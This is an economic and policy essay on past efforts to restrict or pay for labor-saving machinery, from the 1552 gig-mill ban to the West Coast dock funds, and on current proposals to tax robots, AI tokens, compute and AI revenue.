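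A much older English ban dates from 1552, when Parliament outlawed the gig mill, a machine that raised the nap of woollen cloth with teasels on a turning cylinder. The ban remained law for more than 250 years, although clothiers in Gloucestershire ran gig mills openly for much of the eighteenth century. Serious conflict began in the 1790s, when manufacturers elsewhere started to install gig mills together with shearing frames, which mechanized the next step, cutting the nap. The croppers who cut the nap by hand were well paid and hard to replace. In Leeds they kept gig mills out for years by refusing to work for anyone who used them.

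Cloth finishers also hired lawyers and petitioned Parliament to enforce the old statute. Manufacturers replied that the modern gig mill was not the machine the Tudor Parliament had banned. Parliament avoided the question by suspending the statute in 1803 and renewing the suspension every year until it repealed the statute in 1809.

The Luddite attacks began two years later. In Nottinghamshire, stocking knitters broke familiar types of frame, mainly because employers were using them to cut pay and make inferior stockings. In Yorkshire, croppers attacked the gig mills and shearing frames that threatened their trade. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the government sent about 12,000 troops to the affected districts. The authorities hanged seventeen men at York the following January. A bill to regulate the hosiery trade passed the House of Commons but failed in the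 Lords. The campaign delayed the croppers' displacement by a few years at most. According to a contemporary count, Yorkshire had 5 gig mills in 1806 and 72 in 1817, when more than a third of the county's croppers had no work.

India tried a similar ban under a 1985 law, which the central government used to reserve 22 kinds of cloth, including many saris, for handlooms. Powerloom owners delayed the law in the courts until the Supreme Court upheld it in 1993, and three years later the government cut the list to eleven. Inspectors had trouble enforcing the ban because powerlooms ran in thousands of small sheds, and it can take an expert to tell a handloom sari from a powerloom one. The government had added to the problem from the 1950s by limiting the number of looms in large mills to protect handloom weavers. Small powerloom workshops took over much of the market that the mills lost.

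Indian bank unions had a stronger position because the government owned most large banks, which bargained with the unions nationally, so one agreement covered nearly the whole industry. A 1983 settlement restricted the kinds of accounting machines and computers that banks could install, and settlements in 1987 and 1993 loosened the limits. Private banks that opened from the mid-1990s had no such agreements and used computers from the start, so the older banks had to catch up. The unions had slowed computerization by roughly a decade, but they lost much of their control once customers could switch to non-union banks.

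### Paying workers to accept the machine

#### The musicians' recording fund

Radio stations and jukeboxes replaced many live musicians in the first half of the twentieth century. Once a station had bought a record, nobody could legally stop it from playing the record on air. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Improving Productivity* (1971) describes how the American Federation of Musicians pressured the record companies instead. In 1942 the union's president, James Petrillo, forbade members to make recordings. For a while, companies sold stockpiled recordings and recorded singers without instruments, but in 1943 and 1944 they agreed to pay the union a royalty on record sales. The union used the money to hire musicians for free public concerts.

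The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 restricted payments from employers to unions, which forced the companies to stop paying. Petrillo called another recording ban at the start of 1948, and that December the companies agreed to pay an independent trust. The trust's annual spending grew from $900,000 in fiscal 1950 to about $7.4 million in fiscal 1970. Recording musicians complained that they received none of the royalties they generated. In 1964 the union and the companies halved the payments for concerts and gave the other half to the musicians who made the records.

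The royalty did not slow the spread of recorded music. It made records slightly more expensive, but a radio station still paid far less for a record than for a band. It also gave musicians little income. By the late 1960s the trust was paying for more than 300,000 engagements a year, at about $25 each, if the Bureau's figures count musicians each time they played. That was useful extra money, but it could not replace a steady job in a theater or at a radio station.

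#### The West Coast docks

Longshoremen on the US West Coast had more to bargain with, because their work rules kept the ports from using machinery efficiently. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Industry, 1934-65* (1966) lists some of these rules. Each hatch had eight men in the ship's hold, four of them resting while the other four worked. For many kinds of cargo, a sling load could not exceed 2,100 pounds. When a truck delivered goods on a pallet, longshoremen had to unload them onto the pier and stack them on another pallet before the goods could go aboard.

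The union's leaders expected to lose these rules eventually. According to Keesling (1979), in *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends*, they informally decided in 1957 to let employers buy out the rules. Employers had long offered to share the gains from mechanization, but in 1960 they proposed paying for freedom from the rules instead, which meant neither side had to measure the gains. The employers' association still tried to measure them from 1960 to 1963, but Keesling reports that it gave up because it could not accurately quantify the many influences on productivity.

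The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) required employers to pay $5 million a year for five and a half years, on top of the $1.5 million they had already paid under a 1959 agreement. In return for the total of $29 million, employers could change work methods, use labor-saving equipment and run smaller crews, within limits for safety and individual workloads. The annual payment equaled about 5% of the longshore payroll in 1960.

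In return, fully registered longshoremen received:

- a guarantee against layoffs due to automation
- pay for at least 35 hours a week if new methods reduced the available work
- $7,920 on retirement, either at once or in 36 monthly payments of $220, in addition to their pensions
- larger death and disability benefits

The pay guarantee did not cover work lost in a trade slump, and benefits would shrink proportionally if the fund ran short. Employers could also reduce their contributions by up to $13,650 for each day of an illegal stoppage. These terms capped employers' losses regardless of the demand for labor.

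The agreement gave employers no reason to slow automation, though it is sometimes cited as a way to manage it. The employers' total payment was fixed in advance, so it did not rise when they added another forklift. In the adoption condition, the fund added nothing to the price of a machine, while the end of the old work rules lowered the cost of integrating one. The longshoremen gave up their ability to delay machines in exchange for money that protected their incomes.

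For six years the longshoremen needed little protection. Trade grew so fast that, by Keesling's figures, hours worked rose from 23.8 million in 1960 to 26.7 million in 1966, even though each hour moved 40% more cargo. The union asked to drop the pay guarantee. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the two sides distributed the $12.9 million set aside for it, giving each eligible member $1,223. A second agreement provided another $34.5 million over five years, mostly to encourage older men to retire. It offered $13,000 to longshoremen who retired at 62 or later after 25 years of service, less $83.33 for each month they kept working after qualifying, with a maximum deduction of $3,000.

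With containers, tons moved per hour then rose from 1.2 in 1966 to 2.0 in 1970 and 4.7 in 1977, and hours worked fell to 12 million. Although an hour of labor cost almost four times as much in 1977 as in 1960, labor cost per ton had fallen by a third. Keesling estimates the labor savings since 1960 at about $4.1 billion. That figure includes all productivity growth, even the part that came from expensive ships and cranes, so it greatly overstates what employers gained from the agreements alone.

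The first agreement still looks cheap for employers. The local history site FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront* estimates that it saved the industry about $200 million between 1960 and 1966. Valuing the hours saved in Keesling's yearly data gives about $160 million. Employers paid $29 million for these savings, although they also raised wages and pensions during the period.

The benefits were uneven too. Some younger longshoremen called the deal an "old man's contract" because so much of the money went to men near retirement. Partly registered workers, who got work only after the fully registered men, had no claim on the fund. Small stevedoring firms complained that they could not pay the contributions and still compete with companies that invested heavily in equipment.

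#### Charges on containers

The union had not foreseen that shippers would pack and unpack containers away from the docks. Freight forwarders, which combine small shipments, did this at inland warehouses with workers from the Teamsters union. A 1969 agreement reserved some of this work for longshoremen, but the dispute continued and contributed to a 134-day strike in 1971 and 1972, then the longest longshore strike in US history. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Workers, August 1969-July 1975* (1974) reports that under the settlement, employers would pay $1 per long ton on containers that other workers packed or unpacked within 50 miles of a port. The money would help finance a new guarantee of 36 hours' pay a week for fully registered men and 18 hours for partly registered men.

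Freight forwarders complained that the charge was an illegal attempt to stop shipping lines from using their services, and a federal judge struck it down in May 1972, one day after the union and employers announced that the agreement was in force. The pay guarantee survived, with employers liable for up to $5.2 million a year.

East and Gulf Coast ports had charged for containers since 1960, when an arbitration award in New York set a royalty of $1 a ton on container ships, 70 cents on partly converted ships and 35 cents on conventional ones. The money eventually went to longshoremen, mostly as annual payments. Unlike payments into the West Coast fund, royalty payments rose with container use, so the royalty was effectively a tax on automation. But it was too low to stop containers. According to Keesling's data, the labor to move a ton of cargo on the West Coast cost $4.94 in 1960, and a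 container eliminated most of that handling.

New York employers also guaranteed longshoremen a minimum annual income from 1966 in return for smaller crews. The guarantee cost far more than anyone had expected, because containers reduced the work and employers had to pay men who had nothing to do. The West Coast agreement capped the employers' liability and left the workers with the risk that the fund would run short. New York employers carried more of that risk, which gave them good reason to shrink the list of eligible men as quickly as they could.

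### A machine tax that Congress did not pass

Unions negotiated these payments themselves, without a new tax. During the Great Depression, many Americans wanted the government to tax machines directly. *The Machine Taxers* (Woirol 2018) traces the idea from conversations and letters to local newspapers up to proposals in Washington. Professional economists did not support the idea.

In 1940 Senator Joseph O'Mahoney of Wyoming introduced a bill for a "labor differential tax". *Men and Machines* (Wairarapa Times-Age, 1940) describes it as a tax on gross income minus wages and materials. Suppose two manufacturers each sell $1 million of goods and spend $400,000 on materials. If one pays $500,000 in wages, it owes tax on $100,000. If the other pays only $200,000 because it uses more machinery, it owes tax on $400,000. The plan would also have rewarded employers who used more labor than average.

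The columnist William Bruckart ridiculed the bill in *Bruckart's Washington Digest*, suggesting that he might one day have to pay for owning a typewriter. He also said that deciding which machinery saved labor would be a "superhuman task". This was a fair objection to a tax on listed machines, but a weaker one to the formula the newspaper described, which needed only a firm's accounts. The formula was flawed because what remains after wages and materials includes profit, rent and interest as well as the return on machinery, so a firm with a valuable patent and no machines would look heavily automated.

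The effect would also depend on how the law treated services that a firm bought from outside. If a firm today replaced $500 of wages with a $500 software subscription and could deduct the subscription as a material, its tax would not change. If it couldn't, its tax would rise, but so would the tax of a firm that bought software to help its staff.

Senator George Norris of Nebraska objected that the tax would leave people little reason to invent anything. The *Times-Age* piece, which repeated comments from the *Christian Science Monitor*, suggested looking instead at whether payroll taxes discouraged hiring. Congress did not adopt the bill, and interest in machine taxes faded quickly after 1940. Woirol attributes the loss of interest to the rise of the Keynesian view that weak demand caused unemployment, to accusations that supporters of the taxes opposed progress, and to the lack of detail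 in their plans. Wartime hiring also removed the immediate problem of unemployment.

### Keeping people on after the machine arrives

Diesel locomotives did not need the firemen who had tended the boilers of steam locomotives, but in 1937 US railroads agreed to keep firemen on most diesels, as lookouts who could also relieve the engineer. The railroads still switched to diesel, which saved fuel and maintenance even with a fireman on board, and steam had almost disappeared by the end of the 1950s. The agreement slowed the replacement of workers without slowing the new technology much, and the railroads paid for it while they were losing freight to trucks.

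In 1959 the railroads demanded the right to run freight and yard engines without firemen. A presidential commission supported them in 1962, the unions threatened to strike, and in August 1963 Congress ordered binding arbitration, the first time it had done so in a peacetime labor dispute. That November the arbitrators ruled that railroads could eventually remove firemen from 90% of freight and yard crews. Firemen with ten or more years of service could generally keep their jobs until they retired or left, and those with less than two years could be dismissed with severance pay. The award expired in 1966, and the dispute continued until a national settlement in 1972 left the remaining reductions mainly to attrition.

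Newspaper printers had a union rule known as "bogus". When a local advertisement arrived ready to print, union members had to set it in type again, even though the newspaper had already printed it. They then melted the type down. The rule made newspapers pay for using labor-saving material, but the money went toward work that nobody wanted. It would have been cheaper for newspapers to pay printers the same amount without requiring the work.

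Many of them eventually did something close to this. In a 1960 union survey that the Bureau of Labor Statistics cites, 65% of the locals that responded said they no longer followed the practice. Some had informally traded it for longer breaks, sick leave or other paid time off. From 1969 the national union explicitly allowed such trades. Meatcutters in Philadelphia bargained in a similar way over which cuts of meat could reach stores already prepared. In 1971 they agreed to let several cuts arrive prepared, under a contract that raised weekly pay by $30 that year and $25 the next and guaranteed that no member would lose a job because of changes in methods.

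### Telephone operators, whom no policy protected

These cases show how employers and workers responded to restrictions, but it is hard to tell whether workers would have done worse without them. The automation of telephone exchanges offers a partial comparison. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, studied the years from 1920 to 1940, when AT&T replaced operators with mechanical switches in over half of the US telephone network. Because AT&T automated city by city, they could compare changes in young women's employment in cities that had switched with changes in cities that had not yet done so. National events such as the Depression affected both groups of cities, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of automation.

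The change eliminated most operator jobs in the affected cities. It did not reduce the overall employment of young women who entered the labor market afterward, because clerical and service jobs grew, including some new kinds of work. But ten years later, women who were already operators at the time of the change were more likely than comparable women elsewhere to be in lower-paying occupations or to have stopped working.

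In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (2021), Feigenbaum and Gross note that mechanical switching dated from the 1880s, but AT&T began to adopt it only in the late 1910s and took decades to finish. Operators had once made up more than half of the company's workforce, and it had organized much of its business around them. The new equipment had to work with billing, repair and other services, and at first it was profitable only in large markets. High integration costs delayed the start of adoption by about thirty years, longer than the firemen's agreement lasted.

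That delay did not protect the operators who were working when their exchange changed over. A slow national transition could still be abrupt for individual workers, because a city's exchange could switch in a single night. A policy that only spread AI adoption over more years would have the same weakness unless it also gave workers time to move to other work before their own jobs disappeared.

The US payroll data on AI show the opposite pattern, with the youngest workers falling behind. In the 1920s and 1930s, young women could move into growing occupations that did not depend on telephone switching. AI may affect several of a graduate's alternatives at once, so how the operators' successors fared is not a reliable guide to how today's entrants will do.

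### Why AI is harder to control

Unions and governments had most influence where employers could not easily do without a particular group of workers or a particular place.

| Case | Source of control | Who paid | Way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ribbon loom bans | Authority over towns and workshops | Local producers and their customers | Weaving outside the banned area |
| Indian bank agreements | National bargaining with state-owned banks | Banks and customers who waited for better service | New private banks |
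| Recording royalty | Companies needed musicians to make records | Record companies, and probably buyers | Stockpiled recordings |
| West Coast dock fund | A union controlled labor in the ports | Shipping and stevedoring companies | Packing containers inland |
| Firemen on diesels | Unions could stop the trains | Railroads and their customers | Sending freight by truck |

In 1960, one union supplied the longshoremen for nearly every large port on the West Coast, so shipping companies could not easily avoid it. A company that uses AI to process insurance claims can often move the work to another state or country without moving any equipment. Its claims staff probably have no union, since only about 6% of US private-sector workers belonged to one in the mid-2020s. A strike by the remaining staff would also do less damage if the AI product could keep handling claims.

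The machines were also easier to identify. An inspector could see a ribbon loom, and a port could count the tons in a container. But English manufacturers still argued over what counted as a gig mill, and Indian inspectors struggled to tell how weavers had made a sari. AI products are even harder to classify because what matters is how a firm uses them. The firemen's agreement avoided this problem by specifying the crew instead of the machine, and the port contracts and train-crew rules of recent decades do the same. This approach is practical when a task needs someone at a known place, such as a locomotive cab, but harder when the task has no fixed location or crew.

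AI does resemble the record industry in that a few companies supply the most capable models, so a government could collect a charge from them more easily than from every firm that uses AI. The musicians' fund suggests that this is feasible. However, the union could force record companies to pay only because the companies needed musicians for new recordings, whereas an AI company does not need the consent of the claims workers its product replaces. A government would therefore have to compel payment, as the union did with its recording bans.

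Distributing the money would be even harder. The West Coast fund used a list of registered longshoremen, and the arbitrators in the railroad dispute could look up each fireman's years of service. Both settlements let the workforce shrink as people left, which protected existing workers but closed the occupations to newcomers. A similar agreement on AI would pay existing staff and leave out the young applicants whom firms never hired.

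## Taxing robots and automation equipment

A government can use tax law to charge employers for automating, so it doesn't need the bargaining power that the longshoremen had. Politicians have debated a robot tax since 2017, but no national government appears to have adopted one under that name. The closest case is South Korea, which in 2018 reduced the tax credit that larger firms receive for buying automation equipment.

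### Five ways to tax a machine

The simplest robot tax is an excise, which a firm pays on each machine it buys as either a fixed sum or a percentage of the price. A fixed sum raises the price of cheap machines by a larger percentage, so firms might buy fewer, larger machines.

A government can also discourage automation through the tax on profits. Firms deduct the cost of equipment from their taxable profit, and the government can make them spread that deduction over more years or deny part of it. If it offers an investment credit, which takes a share of the purchase price off the tax bill itself, it can reduce the credit.

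A firm pays a layoff charge when it dismisses a worker whose work a machine takes over. Under a tax on imputed wages, the firm pays tax every year on the amount a person would earn for doing the machine's work.

These taxes differ greatly in size. Suppose a $100,000 robot lasts ten years and replaces a worker who earns $50,000 a year. Suppose also that profits are taxed at 24% and future amounts are discounted at 5% a year.

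| Form of tax | Example | Cost to the firm over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Excise | 5% of the purchase price | $5,000 |
| Slower deduction | Over ten years instead of at once | About $4,500 |
| Smaller investment credit | 3% of the price instead of 5% | $2,000 |
| Layoff charge | One year of US payroll tax | $7,650 if the firm dismisses someone, otherwise nothing |
| Tax on the imputed wage | US payroll tax every year | About $62,000 |

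The excise and the two wage-related charges would cost less if firms could deduct them from taxable profit. Even so, the tax on the imputed wage is far larger than the others because it grows with the labor the machine replaces rather than with the machine's price.

The layoff charge is the easiest to avoid, because firms can automate without layoffs by hiring less and not replacing workers who leave. It would therefore miss most of the decline in hiring of young US workers, and it might discourage firms from hiring people for jobs they expect to automate.

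### The debate since 2017

In 2016 Mady Delvaux, a member of the European Parliament from Luxembourg, drafted a report on robotics. It suggested that companies might have to disclose how much robots and AI contributed to their results, so that governments could use this information to set taxes and social security contributions. The Parliament dropped the idea when it adopted its final resolution in February 2017. The resolution could not have created a tax, because the Parliament cannot propose EU laws and every member government must approve EU tax laws.

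The same week, Bill Gates argued that a robot should be taxed similarly to the worker it replaces. *Bill Gates Says Robots Should Be Taxed Like Workers* (Morris, 2017) reports his example of a factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work a year. Gates wanted to use the money for retraining. In the interview, part of which the World Economic Forum (2017) republished, he also said governments should be willing to slow adoption "somewhat" while they worked out how to help the communities most affected.

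Gates did not give a rate, but his example implies a large tax. A single American earning $50,000 in 2017 generated about $13,300 in federal payroll and income taxes. Over ten years, the same annual charge on the robot in the table would cost about $108,000, more than the robot itself.

According to Fortune (2017), Jane Kim, a member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, wanted business owners to pay a tax when a robot took over a person's job. The city did not adopt such a tax.

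Pringle (2026), in *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans*, recalls two objections from 2017. Former US Treasury Secretary Larry Summers said the tax risked becoming "protectionism against progress" and asked why it should single out robots when airport check-in kiosks and word processors also save labor. Robert Seamans, a professor at New York University, argued that a robot tax would reduce investment and growth, and that it would also reduce hiring and slow wage growth where robots make workers more productive. Summers's question is a problem for any tax that lists particular machines, but less so for one based on the work they do. Whether Seamans was right depends on how firms respond, and the Korean reform provides some evidence of this.

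In October 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders published a report by his committee staff that proposed a robot tax on large companies, with the revenue going to workers harmed by AI. The report estimated that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million US jobs within ten years. The staff produced this estimate by asking ChatGPT how much of each occupation's work could be automated. The estimate is weak evidence of how many jobs firms will cut, and it is no help in setting the tax rate.

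In *The choices we make about AI now are critical* (2026), an essay published on his website in August, Gates extended his proposed robot tax to AI tokens, the units of text or data that a model processes. According to Pringle, he expected the tax to slow the move away from human labor "a little" and to pay for retraining and a stronger safety net. He wanted to exempt beneficial uses such as cheaper medicine and education. He replied to earlier critics that they ignored the broader value of work and that a society with so much innovation could tolerate some inefficiency.

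Gates also complained that employers pay payroll tax on a worker but can usually write off a robot immediately. The payroll tax does favor the robot, but the write-off is less of an advantage than it sounds because a firm can deduct wages immediately too.

Others in the technology industry criticized the essay. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, opposed taxing robots and tokens, although Fortune (2026) reports that he was "perfectly fine" with proposals for higher taxes on the very rich. In *Bill Gates has the right diagnosis but the wrong prescription*, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni (2026) agreed that AI is displacing young workers first and eroding the tax base, but argued that two of the essay's three remedies would fail.

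### Taxing a machine as if it earned a wage

In September 2026 Gates described a version that depends less on the type of machine. The News International's *Bill Gates has a plan for AI taking human jobs* (2026) quotes him as saying that the law could define "a unit of labour" and charge the same payroll tax whether a person or a robot delivers it. The US payroll tax for Social Security and Medicare is 15.3% of most wages, split equally between employer and worker.

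Xavier Oberson, a professor of tax law at the University of Geneva, had worked out a similar idea in more detail. He proposed taxing firms on the salary a person would have earned for doing the robot's work. He modelled this on a Swiss rule under which homeowners pay income tax on the rent their home would bring in if they let it. Swiss voters decided in September 2025 to abolish that tax.

For the insurance claim that costs $20 when a worker handles it, the full payroll tax is about $2.84 if the rest of the $20 is wages. Charging the firm the same amount when an AI product handles the claim would remove the product's tax advantage without favoring the worker. If the product's price halves every year and integration and supervision cost $8 per claim, this charge would delay replacement by nearly five months. It would stop replacement permanently only if integration and supervision cost more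 than about $17.16 per claim.

Swiss officials can estimate a home's rent from similar rented homes. A tax office can estimate a machine's equivalent wage in the same way only while firms still employ people to do the work. Nobody today earns a market wage for connecting ordinary telephone calls by hand, so a tax office could not easily estimate the equivalent wage for an automatic exchange. If it kept using the last known wage, it would base the tax on labor that no firm has considered hiring for decades.

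The tax would also fall on work that people never did. Suppose a firm has an AI product read 10,000 old documents. Paying a person $30 an hour to read them, at ten minutes each, would cost $50,000, so the payroll tax would be $7,650. If the information is worth only $500 to the firm, it would never have hired anyone to read them, and the tax would prevent the project without protecting a job. Gates's exemption for beneficial uses would not solve this, because the problem arises in any industry where machines make new work affordable.

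### South Korea's smaller automation credit

In 2002, South Korea introduced a tax credit for equipment that raises productivity. It covered robots, computer-controlled machine tools, automated warehouses and some business software. Firms received the credit on top of ordinary deductions for the cost of equipment and could carry any unused part forward for up to five years.

A new government took office in May 2017 and reduced tax breaks for larger companies, partly to help smaller ones compete. Sources disagree about the credit rates, but the table in Braun (2026), in *Essays on the real Effects of Taxation*, gives them as follows:

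| Size of firm | Credit in 2017 | Credit from 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 7% | 7% |
| Medium | 5% | 3% |
| Large | 3% | 1% |

The Korea Times' *Don't tax the robot* (2025) gives the same rates. The reform left some subsidy in place for firms of every size, so it brought the tax treatment of robots closer to that of other investments. A new tax on top of the normal rules would widen the difference between them.

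In Braun's example, the reform raised the net cost of a $100,000 machine for a medium-sized or large firm from $75,541 to $77,541, or by 2.6%. Cutting the tax credit from 5% to 3% lowered the value of the firm's tax savings from $24,459 to $22,459. The example assumes a 24% profit tax, ten years of deductions and a 5% discount rate.

*Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax* (Holtmann, Braun and colleagues, 2025) uses the reform to study how such a tax affects firms. The version in Braun's dissertation covers 2014 to 2021. It uses the same method as the study of telephone operators, comparing changes over time between groups that the reform affected to different degrees. This approach is reasonable here because the government cut the credit for political reasons, not in response to how much firms were automating.

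#### Fewer robots

For robots, Braun and her co-authors used figures from the International Federation of Robotics, which collects sales data from nearly all major suppliers. The federation reports installations by country and industry, not by firm. The researchers first compared Korean industries and found that installations fell more where larger firms were more common. For each additional percentage point of affected firms, an industry installed about 33 fewer robots a year, or 4.2% of the average before the reform.

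They also compared Korean industries with the same industries in Japan, which has similar incomes and also uses many robots. After the reform, Korean industries installed about 30% fewer robots than this comparison predicts, though the standard error implies a 95% range from about 3% to 50%. A second method, which measured the change in the number of robots, gave a decline that was not quite statistically significant.

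A 30% decline is a large response to a 2.6% increase in cost. Braun notes that investment fell by 17% to 20% in another study when a government withdrew an accelerated deduction. By her figures, that deduction would be worth about $1,800 on a $100,000 machine, slightly less than the cut in the Korean credit, so the Korean result is high but not unheard of.

Other causes probably contributed. Korean installations had already begun to fall in 2017, when firms still had a reason to buy early and claim the higher credit. Electronics and car companies buy many of Korea's robots, so a drop in orders from a few of them could produce much of the same pattern.

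#### Investment and jobs in individual firms

The researchers had no data on each firm's robot purchases, so they used investment in all fixed assets instead. They matched affected firms with small independent firms in the same industry that had similar assets, staff costs, investment and age. Such matches exist because the law does not treat a small subsidiary of a large business group as a small firm. The median firm in the matched sample had only 70 employees. The sample also excludes firms in years when their operating profit exceeded 300 billion won (about $230 million), which probably removes many of the largest robot buyers.

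Braun and her co-authors then divided the sample by how easily firms could raise money, using an index of size and age in which smaller and younger firms count as short of cash. The table shows changes at affected firms relative to their matches. Asterisks mark results that are significant at the 5% level.

| Outcome | All firms | Firms short of cash | Other firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment, in percentage points of total assets | −2.8* | −5.5* | +0.3 |
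| Number of employees | +2% | +2% | +4%* |
| Total staff costs | 0% | 0% | +1% |
| Sales | +1% | +1% | +6%* |

Braun concludes that better-funded firms bought fewer robots and hired more people, while firms short of cash simply invested less. She also argues that the old credit had encouraged wasteful investment, since sales and profits rose at the better-funded firms after the government reduced it.

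The table only partly supports this account. Neither group of firms both invested less and hired significantly more. The firms that added staff invested as much as before, and nobody observed whether they bought fewer robots. They may have hired because their sales were growing for other reasons. The difference in hiring between the two groups is also too small, given the margins of error, to establish that access to cash mattered.

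The size of the effects is another reason for caution. Affected firms cut investment by 2.8% of total assets, almost half the sample's average investment rate of 6%. Using tax records, Kang and colleagues (2024) found that only about a quarter of large firms claimed the credit. If only claimants responded, a 4% average rise in employment would mean a rise of about 16% among them. A two-point cut in one credit is unlikely to have caused such large effects alone. The government also reduced a credit for safety equipment by two points and cut research credits for large firms.

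Braun tried to test whether lower investment itself caused the gains in sales and profit. But the reform barely changed investment at better-funded firms, so it could not be used to isolate the effect of investment. The usual measure of the reform's strength for this purpose was 0.19, while researchers generally look for at least 10. The claim that the credit had caused waste therefore has little direct support.

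### Two readings of the Korean result

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that opposes robot taxes, cites the same study as evidence that such taxes do harm. It stresses that Korea installed far fewer robots while average employment did not change significantly. On this reading, the country gave up productivity without saving jobs. ITIF also says the credit for large firms fell from 7% to 3%, which is twice the actual reduction.

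Holtmann and colleagues give the opposite impression in their abstract, which states that affected firms increased employment. In the full sample, the estimated increase is 2%, with a 95% range from a decline of about 1% to a rise of about 5%. This estimate is too imprecise to show either that the reform created jobs or that it had no effect.

Braun's conclusion is closer to ITIF's than the abstract suggests. She prefers a tax system that treats all equipment alike and sees little need for a robot tax unless automation displaces many more workers. They disagree about the robots that firms did not buy, which ITIF counts as lost productivity. Braun thinks many would have been poor investments, worthwhile only because of the credit. The study's data cannot show who is right because they do not include output per hour and end four years after the reform, a period that covers the pandemic.

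The effect on pay is also uncertain. The better-funded firms employed more people, but their staff costs did not rise significantly, so Braun infers that the new workers earned relatively little. Kang and colleagues likewise found employment rose by 3.8% in a group of mid-sized firms while earnings per worker fell. But in 2018 South Korea also began to limit the working week to 52 hours, starting with employers of 300 or more people. Shorter hours could raise the number of employees without raising the wage bill. Matching firms of similar size removes some of this effect, but perhaps not all.

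The study did not follow individual workers, so it does not show whether anyone kept a job because of the reform. The additional employees may have come from other firms, or they may have otherwise had no work. A government that wants to protect particular workers would need to know which of these happened.

In an article on Hyundai's plans for humanoid robots, ITIF (2026) adds that slower adoption can move investment and production to other countries. This is plausible for an exporter like South Korea, where factories had about 1,012 robots per 10,000 workers in 2023. The reform's evaluation does not test this claim, because the Korean data would show a factory built abroad only as lower investment at home.

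### Do robots replace workers in the firms that buy them?

A robot tax can protect jobs only where robots replace people, and Korean evidence on whether they do is mixed. Asia Business Daily's *Companies Reduced Employment by 2% Due to Robot Adoption* reports Bank of Korea research in which firms that introduced robots cut employment by about 2% relative to firms that did not, while firms that adopted AI tended to add workers. *Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Robots for Employment and Labor Productivity* (Park and Shin, 2025) finds that Korean firms increased employment after adopting either technology, at first only through temporary jobs. Firms that buy robots are often growing anyway, so the effect of the robots is hard to isolate.

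The economist Anders Humlum found that Danish firms that adopted robots expanded output, laid off production workers and hired technical staff. He estimated that robots had raised average real wages by less than 1% but lowered those of production workers in manufacturing by about 5%. A robot tax could therefore have helped these workers even if it reduced average pay. In Finland, according to research that Braun cites, firms that received subsidies for new technology used it mainly to make new kinds of products. Taxing similar equipment there would have protected few existing jobs.

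Robots also become cheaper more slowly than AI. The average price of Korean-made robots stayed at about $22,000 from 2017 to 2019, so even a small tax could delay a purchase for years. For an AI product whose price halves every year, the 2.6% price increase that followed the Korean reform would delay a purchase by about two weeks.

Many firms subscribe to AI products or pay for each use, so they would not pay an equipment tax on AI. The tax would fall on the owner of the data center, which may be in another country.

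## Taxing AI use by tokens, computing power or revenue

A tax on AI use would cover the subscriptions and pay-per-use contracts that an equipment tax misses. Governments could measure use by the tokens a model processes, the computing power it requires or the revenue it brings in. Several members of Congress proposed such taxes in 2026. The rates they have published would raise money but have little effect on when firms replace workers.

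### Who would pay

Businesses that connect their own software to an AI model usually pay by the token, so a token tax could use AI companies' existing billing records. The AI company would add the tax to the customer's bill and send it to the tax authority, much as a shop does with sales tax. A revenue tax would use the company's sales figures and would also cover flat monthly subscriptions. A compute tax would apply earlier in the supply chain, to whoever owns the chips or the data center.

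| Levy | Who sends in the money | What the tax authority measures |
|---|---|---|
| Token tax by value | AI company | Price of the tokens |
| Token tax by number | AI company | Number of tokens |
| AI revenue tax | AI company | Sales of AI services |
| Compute tax | Data center operator or chip buyer | Chips, computing time or electricity |

Taxes on tokens or revenue are appealing partly because a company owes them even if it makes no profit. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are unprofitable and therefore pay no federal corporate income tax.

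The company that sends the tax to the government may not bear its cost. If several AI companies sell similar models for little more than they cost to run, they have to pass nearly all of the tax on to customers. A company with a much better model and a wide profit margin may absorb some of it to keep its sales up. Only the part that customers pay makes replacing a worker with AI more expensive, so a tax that AI companies absorbed entirely would not delay any firm's decision to do so.

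A compute tax reaches AI customers less directly, because data centers pay it first and then pass it on in their prices. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* describes a bill by Representative Andrea Salinas that would charge 1 cent per kilowatt-hour on electricity used by data centers with more than one megawatt of capacity. Salinas expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year. If electricity costs a data center 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and makes up a tenth of an AI product's price, passing on the charge in full would raise that price by 1.25%. The charge would also apply to data centers that stream films or store bank records.

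Taxing the chips that developers use for training would affect prices less directly. A developer has already paid for training by the time it sets a price, so competition may prevent it from recovering the tax from customers. The tax could still slow the replacement of workers by making developers train fewer models or release them later.

### The AI Tax and Work Protection Act

Representatives Greg Casar, Sara Jacobs and Valerie Foushee introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, H.R. 10044, on August 6, 2026. It would tax companies that develop, modify or sell access to certain large, general-purpose AI models. According to a summary by the bill tracker PRIA, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a company would pay either 2% of the fair market value of the tokens it processes or 3% of what it receives for AI services, including some transactions with related companies, whichever is larger.

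Casar said in a New York Times interview, republished in MATR's *The bill to tax A.I. tokens* (2026), that using two measures would stop companies from avoiding the tax by redefining a token. But a new definition would make little difference to a tax on value, because a company that halved the number of tokens and doubled the price of each would owe the same amount. The second measure matters more for AI that a company gives away or builds into another product.

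At the starting rates, the token calculation produces the larger tax only if a company's tokens are worth more than one and a half times its AI revenue. A company with $10 billion in AI revenue would owe $300 million on that revenue, and would owe more only if it processed tokens worth over $15 billion, as a search engine that answers questions for free might. A company that sells most of its tokens at market prices would pay 3% of its AI revenue. Casar's office, in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), describes the token measure more narrowly, as the value of the tokens a company sells. Under that definition, free use would not be taxed, and the token calculation would rarely produce the larger tax.

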